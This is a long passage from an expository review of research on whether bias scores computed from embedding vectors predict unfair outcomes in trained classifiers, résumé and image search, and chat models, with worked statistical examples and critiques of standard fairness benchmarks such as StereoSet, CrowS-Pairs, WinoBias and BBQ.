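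The table shows "equalized odds" before and after FACU. This measure is the gap between men and women in true-positive rates plus the gap in false-positive rates, so a lower value is fairer.

| Model and set-up | Employment | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, frozen | 0.268 → 0.258 | 0.312 → 0.291 | 0.171 → 0.152 |
| Gemma, frozen | 0.264 → 0.248 | 0.291 → 0.288 | 0.094 → 0.141 |
| Phi, frozen | 0.287 → 0.261 | 0.292 → 0.287 | 0.097 → 0.082 |
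| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| Phi, fine-tuned | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

Sixteen of the 18 results improved. The two that got worse were both on the credit data, where the unfairness of fine-tuned Llama nearly doubled. The researchers also compared how often the system gave men and women a positive prediction ("demographic parity") and how accurate it was for each. Across all three measures, 47 of 54 comparisons improved, and average accuracy did not change significantly.

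The improvements are consistent but mostly small. FACU removed at least 85% of the upstream gap in every model, while equalized odds on the employment and income data fell by only 1% to 11%. The changes on the credit data were larger in both directions, but that dataset has just 1,000 records, so chance may account for much of them.

The statistical tests for the fine-tuned models count how many of the nine combinations of model and dataset improved, regardless of the size of the change. Eight improved on equalized odds and eight on demographic parity (p = 0.019 for each). Seven improved on equal accuracy, which isn't significant (p = 0.089), although one passage in the paper describes all three results as significant. The tests treat the nine combinations as independent, but these come from only three models and three datasets. The researchers say that their experiments "do not establish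 a direct or monotonic relationship" between upstream scores and fairness.

### Why the results differ

Debiasing may carry over better when it resembles the final task. FACU changed answers to questions about money, and the systems then made decisions about money. The hate speech experiments debiased one detector and tested another. Kaneko and colleagues mostly changed general associations with gender, which had less to do with the final tasks. But the effect of debiasing can also be narrow. FACU cut Phi's gap by 93% on questions like those used in training, but by only 10% on BBQ and 5% on CrowS-Pairs.

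The amount of fine-tuning probably matters too. Debiasing lasted best in the task with 5,700 examples, and both set-ups in the FACU study left the model's original weights fixed. But freezing RoBERTa made some of the hate speech detectors more biased, so changing the model less is not always better.

The third difference is how much bias the task data contained. On the income data, a logistic regression with no language model predicted high incomes for men and women at rates 32.6 percentage points apart. For fine-tuned Llama, the gap was 30.8 points before FACU and 30.3 after it. Balancing a model's answers about gender and money does little to reduce a gap that the model can relearn from the income data.

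On the employment data, addressing both sources of bias reduced it more than addressing either alone. Besides FACU, the Montreal group tried adding a copy of each training record with the gender switched and the label unchanged, so that gender no longer helped to predict the label. With frozen Llama, FACU lowered equalized odds from 0.268 to 0.258 and the copied records lowered it to 0.262, but together they lowered it to 0.167. The pattern was the same for Gemma and Phi, as one would expect if either source can sustain the bias when the other is gone. On the income data, however, the combination brought much smaller gains for Llama and Phi and made Gemma slightly less fair.

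## Search, ranking and recruitment systems that use the vectors directly

Some systems have almost no trained layer between the vectors and the result. A résumé search, for example, can use an embedding model to turn the job description and each résumé into a vector, then rank the résumés by their cosine similarity to the job description. Image search can rank pictures against a typed query in the same way. In such a system, no later layer learns from labelled decisions to ignore, recover or add to a bias in the vectors. A bias test on the embeddings should therefore be more likely to substitute for a test of the whole system here than elsewhere.

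### From similarity to rank

In the special case where a job description replaces WEAT's target word, and men's and women's résumés replace the two attribute lists, the cosines are the scores the system sorts by. The association score is then the men's average ranking score minus the women's.

Even this association score doesn't determine who gets an interview. Suppose two male applicants score 0.9 and 0.5 and two female applicants score 0.7 each. The men's and women's averages are equal, so the association score is 0, but a recruiter who contacts only the top applicant contacts a man.

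Recruiters often read only the top of a list, so the effect of a bias depends on how close an applicant is to the cut-off. In an invented example, a recruiter reads ten résumés, and the tenth applicant's similarity falls by 0.005 when a woman's name replaces a man's.

| Place | Crowded field | Sparse field |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.704 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.703 | 0.72 |
| 11 | 0.702 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.701 | 0.64 |

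In the crowded field, the applicant drops to 0.698 and twelfth place, and someone else enters the top ten. In the sparse field, the applicant drops to 0.715 and the recruiter reads the same ten résumés as before. The shift in the vectors is the same, but its effect depends on the other applicants, and a score for one name or one résumé contains no information about them.

In real applicant pools, many résumés can be almost equally close to the job. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that résumés from the same occupation as a job were on average only 0.0437 closer to it than résumés from other occupations. The differences among qualified applicants for one job are probably even smaller.

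### Association scores and image search

The most direct evidence for the favourable case comes from models that place pictures and text in the same space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a dog". In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP and Salesforce's BLIP-2 on "zero-shot" searches, with no further training for the task.

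One experiment used 6,000 images of faces, 1,000 for each of six groups such as Black women and Asian men. For each face, the researchers subtracted its average similarity to 25 very negative words from its average similarity to 25 very positive words, then divided the difference by the spread of the similarities. They also retrieved the 500 words closest to the face from a list of about 20,000 and averaged human ratings of how pleasant those words are. For each model, they correlated the two results across the faces in each group.

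Three further experiments reversed the direction of the search or the roles of groups and pleasantness:

| Search starts from | Search retrieves | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Pleasant or unpleasant words | 0.81 |
| Names of groups | Pleasant or unpleasant pictures | 0.78 |
| Pleasant or unpleasant pictures | Names of groups | 0.91 |
| Pleasant or unpleasant words | Faces | 0.78 |

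The paper's main result is an average correlation of 0.83 (± 0.10) over 114 analyses, but 42 of those are baselines that check whether the search works at all, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The lowest correlations in the bias experiments were about 0.5, for Asian men and Black men in BLIP-2.

These correlations are much higher and steadier than most of those for fine-tuned models, partly because the association score and the search use the same similarities. Ghate and colleagues anticipate the objection that this makes the link trivial, and reply that a trivial link wouldn't vary in strength between groups. They have a point, since the association test samples only 50 words while the search covers 20,000, and the sample is evidently a better guide for some groups than for others.

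A bigger limitation is that each correlation is calculated within one model, as in *Bias after Prompting*, and here also within one group. In the first experiment, a high correlation means that among Black women's faces, those with more negative scores tend to retrieve more negative words. The correlation could be just as high if the faces of all six groups retrieved equally pleasant words on average. It therefore measures how closely the search follows the vectors, not how unequally it treats the groups. The baseline with pleasant pictures and words, which didn't compare social groups, had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87.

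A second paper from some of the same researchers does compare many models, but on a different outcome. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models and report correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 between bias scores and "downstream performance". Performance here means accuracy on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks, so the correlations don't show whether biased vectors lead a system to treat groups of people differently.

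The highest correlations also came from tests that don't involve people. More accurate models associated flowers more strongly with pleasantness and weapons more strongly with unpleasantness, which is closer to knowledge than to prejudice. For gender, the two significant correlations were negative (−0.51 and −0.27). These tests are based on the expectation that women have the more pleasant associations, so more accurate models tended to associate pleasantness more with men.

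### Names on résumés

Wilson and Caliskan measured who was selected instead of using the association score. They used three embedding models, all built on the open language model Mistral 7B, to compare 554 résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put a first name typical of Black men, Black women, white men or white women at the top of each résumé. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American. They then took the résumés most similar to each job description and tested whether the groups appeared equally often.

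The study made 27 comparisons, one for each pairing of model and occupation. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of them. Women's names had a significant advantage in 11.1% and men's names in 51.9%, according to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), which discusses the study. White men's names were favored over Black men's names in all 27.

Wilson and Caliskan changed only the name, so their experiment shows that a bias in document vectors can affect the selection when no other step comes between the two. It doesn't show that WEAT would have predicted the result, because they didn't compare the selections with an association score. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* adds that the experiment doesn't identify the cause. The models may have learned social associations, or they may respond to how common a name is.

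The frequency of the names is a plausible explanation. The researchers chose the first set of names to match the make-up of the US population, so the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. Changing how names were matched by frequency could switch the majority of comparisons from favouring white names to favouring Black ones. When the researchers shortened the résumés, so that the name made up more of the text, the number of biased outcomes rose by 22.2%. The results of a selection test therefore depend on its designer's choices, much as WEAT results depend on the word lists.

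The result also doesn't extend to every kind of automated screening. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often thirteen chat models answered "yes" to candidates of different races and genders. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one that favoured white candidates and the only one that significantly favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points. A company that replaces an embedding search with a chat model, or the reverse, needs to test for bias again.

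### Gender markers and places in the ranking

*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether a freelancer's rank changes when only the signs of gender in their profile change. The researchers, who work at Malt, a platform for freelancers, used Google's Gemini models to write 4,019 freelancer profiles in five languages, along with 200 project descriptions and 200 short search queries. For 669 of the profiles, they made a "twin" that differs only in signs of gender such as pronouns, grammatical endings and job titles. They then ranked both versions against the same competitors with eleven embedding models.

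They report three measures. Top-ten overlap considers the cases in which at least one version of a profile reaches the top ten and gives the share in which both do. Average shift is the number of places between the two versions, whichever is higher. Direction runs from −1, when the shifts consistently favour the masculine version, to 1, when they favour the feminine one. These results are for the project descriptions:

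| Model | Language | Top-ten overlap | Average shift | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 base | English | 1.00 | 0.41 | −0.99 |
| E5 base | French | 0.20 | 525 | −0.99 |
| Qwen3 | French | 0.83 | 106 | −0.22 |
| Arctic Embed v2 large | French | 0.74 | 114 | −0.04 |
| Arctic Embed small | Spanish | 1.00 | 100 | 0.02 |
| PPLX Embed | Spanish | 0.46 | 109 | −0.11 |

E5 base has the same direction score in English and French, but the practical effects are very different. In English, the two versions are on average less than half a place apart, and the top ten never changes. In French, only one of the two versions reaches the top ten in 80% of the cases that count. The direction score doesn't measure the size of the shifts, so it can be extreme even when the bias barely affects the ranking.

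The two Spanish rows show that the average shift can also mislead. Both models move profiles by about 100 places on average, but the top ten stays the same with one model and changes in more than half the cases with the other. Most of the movement happens far down the list, where recruiters don't look. Jouanneau and colleagues also warn that the small Arctic model, trained mainly for English, may seem stable in Spanish because it barely responds to the grammar.

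All eleven models had a perfect top-ten overlap in English and Dutch. This doesn't contradict Wilson and Caliskan's results, because each test covers only the cues it changes. Wilson and Caliskan varied names, while the English twins differ only in a few pronouns. The new dataset's profiles are also invented and mostly for technical, white-collar work, so the exact figures may not carry over to real applicants.

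### Similarity between men's and women's biographies

Companies often fine-tune an embedding model before using it to match people with jobs. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) tested six multilingual embedding models, four of them fine-tuned, on 99,000 biographies from Bias in Bios. Yadav measured the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies in the same occupation, and treats a lower value as more bias because the model represents men and women in the same job less alike.

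The average fell from 0.776 for the original E5 base model to 0.599 after knowledge distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another's output. A larger distilled model scored 0.585. Both drops were consistent across all 28 occupations. Training the base model to separate relevant from irrelevant pairs of documents lowered the average by only 0.012, which was not significant. Yadav concludes that distillation increases bias.

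The similarity scores are weak evidence for this. The average falls when men's biographies move away from women's, but also when all biographies spread out regardless of gender. When Yadav subtracted the average vector or removed the main directions of variation, the difference between the distilled and original models became unstable and sometimes reversed. Yadav therefore relies partly on StereoSet, where both distilled models placed stereotyped completions about professions slightly closer to the context than anti-stereotyped ones, by 0.013 and 0.007.

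Yadav did not measure any rankings and acknowledges that bias in the vectors doesn't prove bias in the recommendations. A job search ranks people by how similar their vectors are to the job's vector, so two people can tie even when their own vectors are far apart. For example, if the job is at (1, 0) and two applicants are at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), both have a cosine of 0.8 with the job but only 0.28 with each other. Conversely, two applicants with nearly identical vectors can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off when many applicants have similar scores.

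### A scoring network after the vectors

Many recruitment systems pass the vectors to a network that predicts a score for each applicant instead of ranking applicants by similarity. Biased labels are then a problem again. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) built such networks with nine embedding models, including fastText, GloVe and two from OpenAI. They used data on 24,000 invented applicants, each with a short biography, a list of qualifications, a fair score and a score biased by gender.

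The researchers trained the networks on the biased scores, as a company would have to if it had only its past decisions to train on. They then checked how many of the 100 applicants with the highest fair scores also appeared in each network's top 100. The recall gap is the difference between the share of these men and the share of these women who did. The researchers ran this test on the original biographies and on versions without names, pronouns and titles. They also trained separate networks to predict gender.

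| Measure, range over nine embedding models | Original biographies | Gender cues removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gender predicted correctly | 96.9% to 99.5% | 74.5% to 80.2% |
| Recall gap in the top 100 | 0.49 to 0.63 | 0.09 to 0.21 |

With GloVe and the original biographies, the network found 98% of the best men and 35% of the best women. Removing the gender cues made gender harder to predict and narrowed the gap in recall between men and women for all nine embeddings, so the information in the vectors contributed to that gap.

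But the embeddings that revealed gender most clearly did not produce the widest gaps. Across the nine models, the published figures give a rank correlation of −0.29 between gender prediction and the recall gap with the original biographies, and −0.32 with the altered ones. OpenAI's larger model made gender easiest to predict with both sets, yet its gap with the original biographies was the second narrowest. Nine models are too few for a firm conclusion, and Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tuned each network separately to balance accuracy and fairness, which may have hidden a relationship. As in the admissions study, gender prediction is also a different measure from WEAT. Still, choosing the embedding with the least gender information would not have produced the fairest network with either set of biographies.

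### When a model's answers and its vectors disagree

Two outputs of the same model can also differ in bias. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, studied four open chat models that accept pictures. They generated more than 800 images of people working in 15 occupations, with each person's gender impossible to see, and asked the models to guess "male" or "female". The models answered "male" for 82% to 88% of the florists and 88% to 97% of the hairdressers, although most people in both jobs in the United States are women.

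To measure the internal associations, the researchers compared the vectors for small patches of each image with 21 male and 21 female words, then counted how many of the 20 nearest words were male and how many were female. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, more of the nearest words were female in the middle layers, but this difference shrank or reversed before the last layer.

The internal association still affected the answers. In a test with 20 images, removing a gender direction from one middle layer of Qwen2-VL reduced the share of nurses the model called female from 65% to 30%. So a vector score can measure something that influences the output, even when the score points in the opposite direction from the output.

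Developers also reuse a model's image vectors for search, without asking the model any questions. In a preliminary test, Marin-Llobet and colleagues took each ambiguous image and retrieved its nearest neighbours from a small gallery of clearly male and clearly female people. About 70% to 80% of the neighbours were female for florists and preschool teachers, and almost none were for construction workers. These results matched the model's internal associations better than its chat answers did, so someone who tested only the chat answers would have predicted the wrong gender skew in the search results.

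The researchers don't claim that deployed search systems behave like this. The gallery showed women indoors in service settings and men outdoors doing physical work, so the search may have matched the setting instead of gender. The vectors also crowd together, which makes nearest neighbours unreliable even after correction.

### Why the ranking still needs measuring

A bias score computed from the vectors comes closest to testing the system itself when the system ranks by the same similarities without further training and the tester uses real queries and documents. The tester then already has every number needed for the ranking, so sorting them takes almost no extra work and shows who reaches the top ten. A score from short word lists is quicker to obtain, but it leaves out the documents and how they rank against each other.

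An average over many rankings can also hide unfair results. A common US employment standard treats a selection as unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose the ratio of the lowest group's rate to the highest averages 0.85 across a company's job advertisements and follows a bell curve. About 16% of the advertisements fall below 0.80 if the standard deviation is 0.05, and about 31% do if it is 0.10. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, using the 2024 résumé data. In the research on hiring tools that they reviewed, 75% of results had no estimate of variability.

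A recruiter usually makes the final choice but may not correct a biased ranking. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose between job candidates with the help of AI recommendations. They tended to follow biased recommendations unless the bias was obvious.

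## How to test the trained system, and the weaknesses of those tests

A model-level test measures what the system decides, so it doesn't rely on the word vectors to predict the system's behaviour. Its result still depends on which cases the tester chooses, how people have labelled them and how the tester words the questions. Many standard benchmarks have serious faults in these areas, and a good result on one task is weak evidence that the system will do well on another.

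### Choosing the decision, the groups and the error

The tester must first establish what the system decides and who is harmed when it decides wrongly. Suppose a social network lets a hate speech detector delete posts automatically. Missed abuse harms the people a post attacks, while a wrongful deletion harms the post's writer. The tester should therefore compare rates of missed abuse across groups of targets, such as men and women, and rates of wrongful deletion across groups of writers, such as speakers of different dialects. This requires labeling the test posts by both the target's group and the writer's group.

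Which error matters more depends on the task. In coreference resolution, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues consider missed links worse than false ones, because a system that fails to connect "she" with "farmer" leaves women out of the occupation. *HALF* (2025) extends this reasoning to collections of fairness tests. It sorts them by field, such as medicine, law and education, gives more weight to fields where errors do more damage, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. The paper acknowledges that the weights are a matter of judgement. The separate results are more useful to a developer with one product, because a combined score can hide a bad result in that product's field.

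The tester should choose which groups to compare and which type of error to measure before looking at any results. If a system treats everyone equally and the tester makes ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false finding of bias is about 40%.

### Finding realistic cases

The test cases should resemble those the system will process in use. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, whether the posts are aimed at men or women. The table shows its precision on a balanced test set, where half the posts are hateful, and on hypothetical traffic in use, where 5% of the posts aimed at men and 20% of those aimed at women are hateful.

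| Test data | Precision, posts aimed at men | Precision, posts aimed at women |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 89% | 89% |
| Real traffic | 30% | 67% |

The balanced test shows no gap in precision, but in real traffic the gap is 37 points. Recall would be equal in both. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), which compared methods for reducing bias, found that artificially balanced test data could make the improvements look substantially larger than they were on realistic data.

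Labelling errors can also hide bias. Suppose 250 posts attack women, but the people labelling them recognise only 200 as hateful. A detector trained on similar labels catches 160 of those 200 and none of the other 50. Its measured recall is 80% (160 of 200), but its true recall is 64% (160 of 250). If the same people recognise all the abuse aimed at men, the test will understate the gap in recall between the two groups. No calculation on the finished labels can reveal this problem, but having several people label each post, including members of the groups under attack, may reduce it.

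Suitable data are also scarce. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who had to label their own test tweets, urge other researchers to add group labels to more datasets.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose the tester has 200 hateful posts aimed at men and 200 aimed at women. The detector catches 172 of the first and 160 of the second, so recall is 86% and 80%, and the gap is 6 points. Another sample of posts would give a somewhat different gap. For recalls p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ hateful posts, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

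(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

If a tester drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

| Hateful posts per group | Measured gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 points | −1.3 to 13.3 points |
| 2,000 | 6 points | 3.7 to 8.3 points |

The smaller test's result is compatible with both no gap and a gap of 13 points. Reporting that the difference "was not significant" would be accurate, but it wouldn't be evidence that the detector is fair. If the company had decided beforehand to accept a gap of at most 3 points, the smaller test couldn't show whether the detector met that limit, while the larger one would show that it failed to.

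The larger test requires a lot of labelling. If one post in ten is hateful, someone must label about 20,000 posts for each group to find 2,000 hateful ones. Ten times as much data makes the interval only about three times narrower, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

Testing two versions of the same post can give a more precise answer from fewer cases. Suppose the tester rewrites 200 hateful posts so that each has a version aimed at men and one aimed at women. The detector again catches 172 of the versions aimed at men and 160 of those aimed at women. It gives both versions of most posts the same result, but it catches only the version aimed at men for 14 posts and only the version aimed at women for 2. The gap is still 6 points, but the interval is now about 2 to 10, because differences between one post and another no longer add noise. The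 disadvantage is that some insults for women have no male equivalent, and a rewritten post may be one that nobody would write.

These intervals account only for chance in which posts were sampled, not for faulty labels or random variation between training runs. Someone comparing two debiasing methods, rather than checking one finished detector, should therefore train the detector several times with each method.

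Scores that average absolute differences also need a correction for sample size. Suppose a model is equally likely to make the main character of a story a man or a woman. In 30 stories about nurses, the share of men and the share of women will differ by about 14 percentage points on average through chance alone. With 64 stories, they will differ by about 10. Averaging over many occupations doesn't remove this error, because absolute differences can't cancel out, so testers should compare models using the same number of outputs.

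### Testing again after a change

Changing the threshold can change a gap even when the vectors and the network stay the same. Suppose the detector gives each post a score from 0 to 1, and that 100 hateful posts aimed at each group score as follows:

| Score | Aimed at men | Aimed at women |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 80 | 60 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 6 | 20 |
| Below 0.5 | 14 | 20 |

If the company deletes posts that score above 0.5, recall is 86% and 80%. If it raises the threshold to 0.7 to avoid wrongful deletions, recall falls to 80% and 60%, and the gap grows from 6 to 20 points. An association test would give the same result at both thresholds, since it doesn't use the threshold.

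With language models, how the developer asks the question can matter as much. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) adapted existing bias benchmarks to ask each question in two forms. One form asks about a single person, as in "Should the school hire Mary?", and the other makes the model choose between Mary and James. For gender, they scored how much more often a model favoured one side than the other, from −1 to 1. On favourable scenarios, a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights scored about 0 when it judged people singly. When it had to choose, it scored 0.77 in favour of women, which amounts to choosing the woman almost nine times in ten.

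The forced choice revealed stronger preferences in nearly all the gender comparisons among the ten main models, but the two forms didn't differ significantly when the text contained enough information to answer the question. A company that tests a tool by having it rate candidates one at a time therefore can't assume the result will hold when a recruiter asks it to choose between two.

How a question reaches the model can also affect the answer. Researchers mostly test commercial models through an API, a connection for programmers, while the public uses a chat website or app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes by sending identical questions through both to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. The researchers switched off memory and web search where they could,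 opened a new chat for each question and sent both copies of the question within seconds of each other.

Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chatbots. The difference was significant on some benchmarks, including BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias. Changing the API's settings and adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions did not reliably remove the differences. Wang and colleagues scored BBQ by the share of correct answers, so the difference doesn't show that the chatbots are more prejudiced. They also couldn't confirm that the API and the chatbots used exactly the same model versions.

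This is some of the recent work that comes closest to comparing benchmark scores with the products people use, but its questions came from benchmarks, not from users.

### Faults in standard benchmarks

Ready-made benchmarks save testers from collecting cases, but the cases vary in quality. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender, a smaller set of pronoun sentences similar to WinoBias. Four of the researchers checked random samples of about 100 sentence pairs, and all 120 Winogender templates, for faults. They estimated how many pairs had no faults, and how many had none or only basic ones, such as spelling mistakes, several changes between the paired sentences or a wrong label.

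| Benchmark | No faults | No faults, or only basic ones |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, Type 1 (needs knowledge of the world) | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, Type 2 (grammar is enough) | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

"Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon" takes its title from a StereoSet item that is supposed to test for racial stereotypes. The item begins with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon, with "Norwegian" misspelled, and the model then has to choose between two sentences about an exchange student. A CrowS-Pairs item compares a Scottish horse with an American one. In another, the model has to choose whether Vince, who had very little money, was poor or rich. "Poor" follows logically from the description, so choosing it isn't evidence of bias.

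The scoring of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also has problems. Both treat 50% as the ideal score, but some of their "anti-stereotypes" are false, irrelevant or offensive, and a good model need not favor those half the time. They also give every pair the same weight, however harmful the stereotype, and neither tests whether a score differs significantly from 50%.

The percentages count the faulty pairs but don't measure how much the faults change a model's score. Some may have little effect, and Blodgett and colleagues did not rescore any models without the faulty pairs. The faults in WinoBias matter most for the dispute over embedding-level tests, because many of the experiments used it to measure bias in the finished system. In one WinoBias sentence, "The supervisor berated the accountant for his poor behavior", the answer key links "his" to the supervisor, though most readers would choose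 the accountant. Errors like this add noise, which could weaken a correlation with any vector score. But in Katô and Miyao's experiment with matched word lists, WEAT scores had correlations of up to 0.91 with the WinoBias gap, so WinoBias can't be mostly noise.

### Rewording and reformatting the questions

Many testers write sentence templates, such as "The situation makes ___ feel ___", and fill the blanks with different people and emotions. Templates produce thousands of cases without any need for group labels. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) tested whether the wording affects the result. The researchers took templates from earlier studies of four tasks and reworded them while keeping roughly the same meaning, for instance by changing the tense or using a synonym. A small group of language-processing experts reviewed the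 new versions. The researchers tested RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned for sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and inference. For the fourth task, filling in blanks, they used the log probability score.

In sentiment analysis, 13 of 40 reworded templates led to a different conclusion from the original. Nine went from a significant lean towards men to no significant lean, three went from no significant lean to a significant lean towards men, and one reversed the direction of the lean. Some of these changes may be small, since a slight shift can move a result across the significance threshold. The inference results changed more. The model's gap between male and female words went from −0.114 to 0.175 when the researchers changed the sentence from active to passive voice.

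The most dramatic changes were in the fill-in-the-blank test. The table shows the share of traits that RoBERTa associated more strongly with male words:

| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| "X is Y" | 22% | 21% |
| "X was Y" | 67% | 71% |
| "X can be described as Y" | 6% | 3% |

In these figures, the positive and negative traits rise and fall together, and the difference between them stays between −4 and 3 points. The wording mostly changes how much more probability the model gives to male words in general, and has much less effect on whether it describes men more favourably than women. Comparing the two kinds of trait therefore gives a steadier result than looking at either alone. The toxicity results are more relevant to model-level testing, because this test measures word probabilities rather than the behaviour of a finished system. In the toxicity tests, rewording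 reduced a measure of unequal false alarms from 7.69 to 5.78 and raised the equivalent measure for missed toxic comments from 1.22 to 2.77.

Current models' scores on bias tests change with the format of the questions. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, five times in each of 22 formats. The formats differed only in how they listed the answer choices and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. For a typical model and category of bias, the format accounted for 55% to 61% of the variation in BBQ scores and 85% to 90% on a second benchmark.

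Those percentages don't measure how large the changes were. The calculation covers one model at a time, and the only other source of variation is the difference between repeated runs. If a model answers almost identically every time, even a tiny effect of format will account for nearly all the variation. The scores themselves are more informative. On BBQ's scale of −1 to 1, the model GLM 4.7 Flash scored −0.002 on questions about physical appearance in one format and 0.122 in another. Because −0.002 is practically zero, the model looked unbiased in the first format and somewhat biased in the second. Tang and colleagues describe changes like this as reversals of direction, which is less accurate. The difference is still a problem for anyone relying on a single format.

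In the examples that Tang and colleagues plot, models move up and down the whole ranking as the format changes. Ranking models therefore doesn't solve the problem of sensitivity to format, although *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) suggests that a model's place among comparable models is more relevant than a raw score such as 0.85.

Tang and colleagues propose observing models in conversation instead. Two copies of a model discuss a question, one with an assigned identity such as "a Black physician", and the researchers record how often each copy defers to the other. Across 8 million conversations, they found patterns specific to each model that recurred on different benchmarks. The conversations are simulated, so this method also does not show what happens to real users. A simpler remedy for a company testing its own product is to use the product's exact prompt and format, and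 to test several variants if users write their own prompts.

### Whether benchmarks predict realistic use

Even a benchmark with faultless questions might not predict how a model behaves in ordinary work. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) compared a standard test of gender and occupation with three writing tasks: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a description of an imaginary customer with that job, and a short text about such a person for learners of English. They call tests based on such writing tasks RUTEd, for "realistic use and tangible effects".

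The standard test gave the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities of male and female next words. For the writing tasks, the models produced 30 or 64 texts for each of the 40 WinoBias occupations, and the researchers counted how many were about men and how many about women. They used the same three measures throughout:

- Neutrality is the average absolute difference between the male and female shares.
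- Skew is the average male share minus the average female share.
- Stereotype is the average share that fits the occupation's stereotype minus the share that goes against it.

If 80% of a model's stories about nurses are about women and 90% of its stories about carpenters are about men, the differences between the shares of stories about women and men are 0.6 for nurses and 0.8 for carpenters. Neutrality and stereotype are both 0.7, but skew is only 0.1 because the lean toward women for nurses cancels most of the lean toward men for carpenters.

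The researchers could run the standard test on seven models, three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. The rank correlations between the standard test and the writing tasks averaged 0.12:

| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Customer descriptions | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Texts for learners of English | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

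With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so this experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The researchers also checked whether the model with the best standard score was the least biased in each writing task. It wasn't in any of the nine comparisons, but random picks would also have missed the least biased model all nine times with a probability of about one in four. For skew and stereotype, the researchers counted the most negative score as the least biased, so a model that wrote only about women would have ranked as least biased on skew. It would have been better to count the score closest to zero as the least biased.

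Lum and colleagues conclude that even tests of model behaviour fail to predict bias in realistic use. Their comparison with the standard test doesn't quite support this, because that test uses next-word probabilities, which other researchers class as an internal measure. Comparing the three writing tasks with one another supports it better, because all three are scored on finished text. Across nine models, now including GPT-4 and Mixtral, the average correlations were 0.04 between stories and customer descriptions, 0.06 between stories and learners' texts, and 0.18 between descriptions and learners' texts. The tasks used the same occupations and measures, yet a model that wrote balanced stories was hardly more likely than any other to write balanced customer descriptions.

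The sample is small, and all the models are old. The writing tasks only approximate real use. Each had one main prompt, and nobody measured whether the stories influenced any children. Lum and colleagues warn that a teacher shouldn't choose a model based on the study's English exercises, but should test the texts they intend to use. They recommend using records of real conversations and studying the effects on people, which none of the benchmark work described here has done.

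A varied set of benchmarks can still show a developer where to look more closely for problems. *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* argues that most of the damage from benchmarks comes from ranking models by a single score, as if one model could be the fairest for every application.

### What survives of the case for embedding-level tests

These weaknesses strengthen the case for embedding-level tests. If a model-level test is expensive, sensitive to wording and valid for only one task, a quick calculation on the vectors may seem no worse. Abramski and colleagues point out that output tests tend to be tied to one context and give no overall measure of bias. However, the near-zero correlations between writing tasks suggest that a model may not have a single overall level of bias.

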